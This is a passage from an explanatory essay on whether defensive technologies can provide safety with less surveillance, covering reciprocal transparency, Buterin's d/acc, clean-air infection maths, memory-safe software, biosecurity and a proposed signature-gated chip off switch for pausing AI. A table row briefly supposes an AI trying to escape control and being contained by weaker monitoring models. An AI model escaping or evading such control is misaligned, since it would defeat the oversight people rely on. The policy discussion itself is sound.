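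The murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020 is good evidence for Brin's view. The police first described the death as a medical incident. But Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old passer-by, had filmed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and her video helped convict the officer.

Cameras that officials control have a weaker record. In a trial of more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, D.C., Yokum and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned body cameras to about half and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. This suggests that recording officials achieves little by itself, though it was not a test of Brin's second city, because the police decided what happened to the footage.

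The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that mutual exposure doesn't make people equal. A police officer who learns a citizen's secrets can do much more with them than the citizen can do with the officer's. Reciprocal transparency therefore works best where citizens can already sue or vote out officials. It is also poorly suited to monitoring dangerous technology, because publishing live pictures from a virus laboratory or an AI company could help an attacker. Inspectors could still publish how many sites they visited, what each search cost and how often they were wrong.

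### Defences that need no list of suspects

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather make attacks fail. He proposed this in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", and later discussed the essay with 80,000 Hours. He calls the approach d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin, 2025, *Vitalik's new article*). It is a form of differential technological development that puts most of the effort into speeding up protective technologies, and favours those that do not give a central authority more power. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists computer security, defence against disease, physical resilience and better ways for the public to judge information among the fields d/acc covers.

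Clean indoor air is a good example of safety that takes less surveillance. The standard Wells–Riley equation gives a person's chance of infection in a shared room as 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q), where I is the number of infectious people, q the infectious doses each releases per hour, p the volume of air a person breathes per hour, t the time in hours and Q the volume of clean air supplied per hour. In a classroom that gets 300 cubic metres of clean air an hour, one infectious pupil might release 20 doses an hour. If the others each breathe half a cubic metre an hour for six hours, each has an 18 per cent chance of infection. Tripling the clean air, with filters or germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, lowers that chance to about 6 per cent.

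Filters work on unknown viruses as well as known ones, and nobody has to find out who made a virus for them to work. But people also infect each other at home and on buses. In a trial in Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas. Respiratory infections were about 9 per cent lower with the lamps, but the difference could be due to chance.

Secure software could protect people in a similar way. Google began writing new parts of Android in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and the share of Android's security flaws due to such errors fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both put in more effort, the increase can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

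AI that finds software flaws could make software much more dangerous before making it safer, and a short delay in releasing such AI might give defenders time to fix the flaws first. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently have the same chance x of finding any one of them. If defenders fix what they find, attackers are left with 100 × x × (1 − x) usable flaws on average. That is 9 when x is 10 per cent, 25 when it is 50 per cent, and about 1 when it is 99 per cent. The calculation leaves out new flaws and old machines that nobody updates.

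### When attack stays cheaper

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defence can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to protect people everywhere. In 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grants, takes the opposite view of the worst biological risks.

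Physical barriers are the best support for his position, because a virus can evolve to escape a vaccine more easily than it can evolve to pass through a good filter. If reusable respirators cost $30 each, buying one for every American would cost about $10 billion, far less than a pandemic would. But the masks would help only if people put them on in time, and they would not protect crops or wild animals. Defence may therefore have the advantage over attack for some pathogens but not for others.

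Comparing costs is a useful start, but a cheap defence that fails once in a hundred attacks is good enough against burglars and not against something that could kill billions. The evidence needed to settle whether less surveillance can provide the same safety differs between technologies.

| Threat | Main defence | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne virus | Clean air, respirators, fast vaccines | Whether infections fall sharply when a whole town is equipped, and whether people wear masks early enough |
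| Attacks on software | Safer languages, rapid repair of flaws | Whether skilled testers need more time and money to break in each year, including into old systems |
| Mirror bacteria | Drugs for patients, little for the environment | Whether experiments on harmless mirror molecules show that immune systems and natural predators could cope |
| A bomb as simple as "easy nukes" | None that could shield a city | Whether the ingredients give off anything that detectors could find at a distance |
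| AI that escapes control | Secure computers, monitoring by other AI | Whether defenders with weaker AI can repeatedly contain a stronger model that is trying to get out |

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, calls for funding now to speed up work on verification and on technologies that help society withstand AI-driven disruption, because both would be useful even if the worst risks never appeared.

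### Buterin's off switch

Coinlive reports that Buterin proposes two strategies for AI safety in addition to defence. One would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm. The other is a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He would use it only if liability looked too weak.

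In his design, every industrial AI machine would contain a chip that let it run only if it received fresh digital signatures each week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not keep an ally's computers running while they switched off a rival's. They also would not need to know what anyone was computing. In theory, this makes it one of the least intrusive ways to enforce a pause.

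The switch would still be very powerful. If all three signatures were required, any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI, including harmless uses, by refusing to sign. A critic quoted by Coinlive called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was daunting, but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult.

Even a 99 per cent cut in computing power might leave enough chips running to train another Astra, so inspectors might still be needed to check that nobody was gathering them for a single project.
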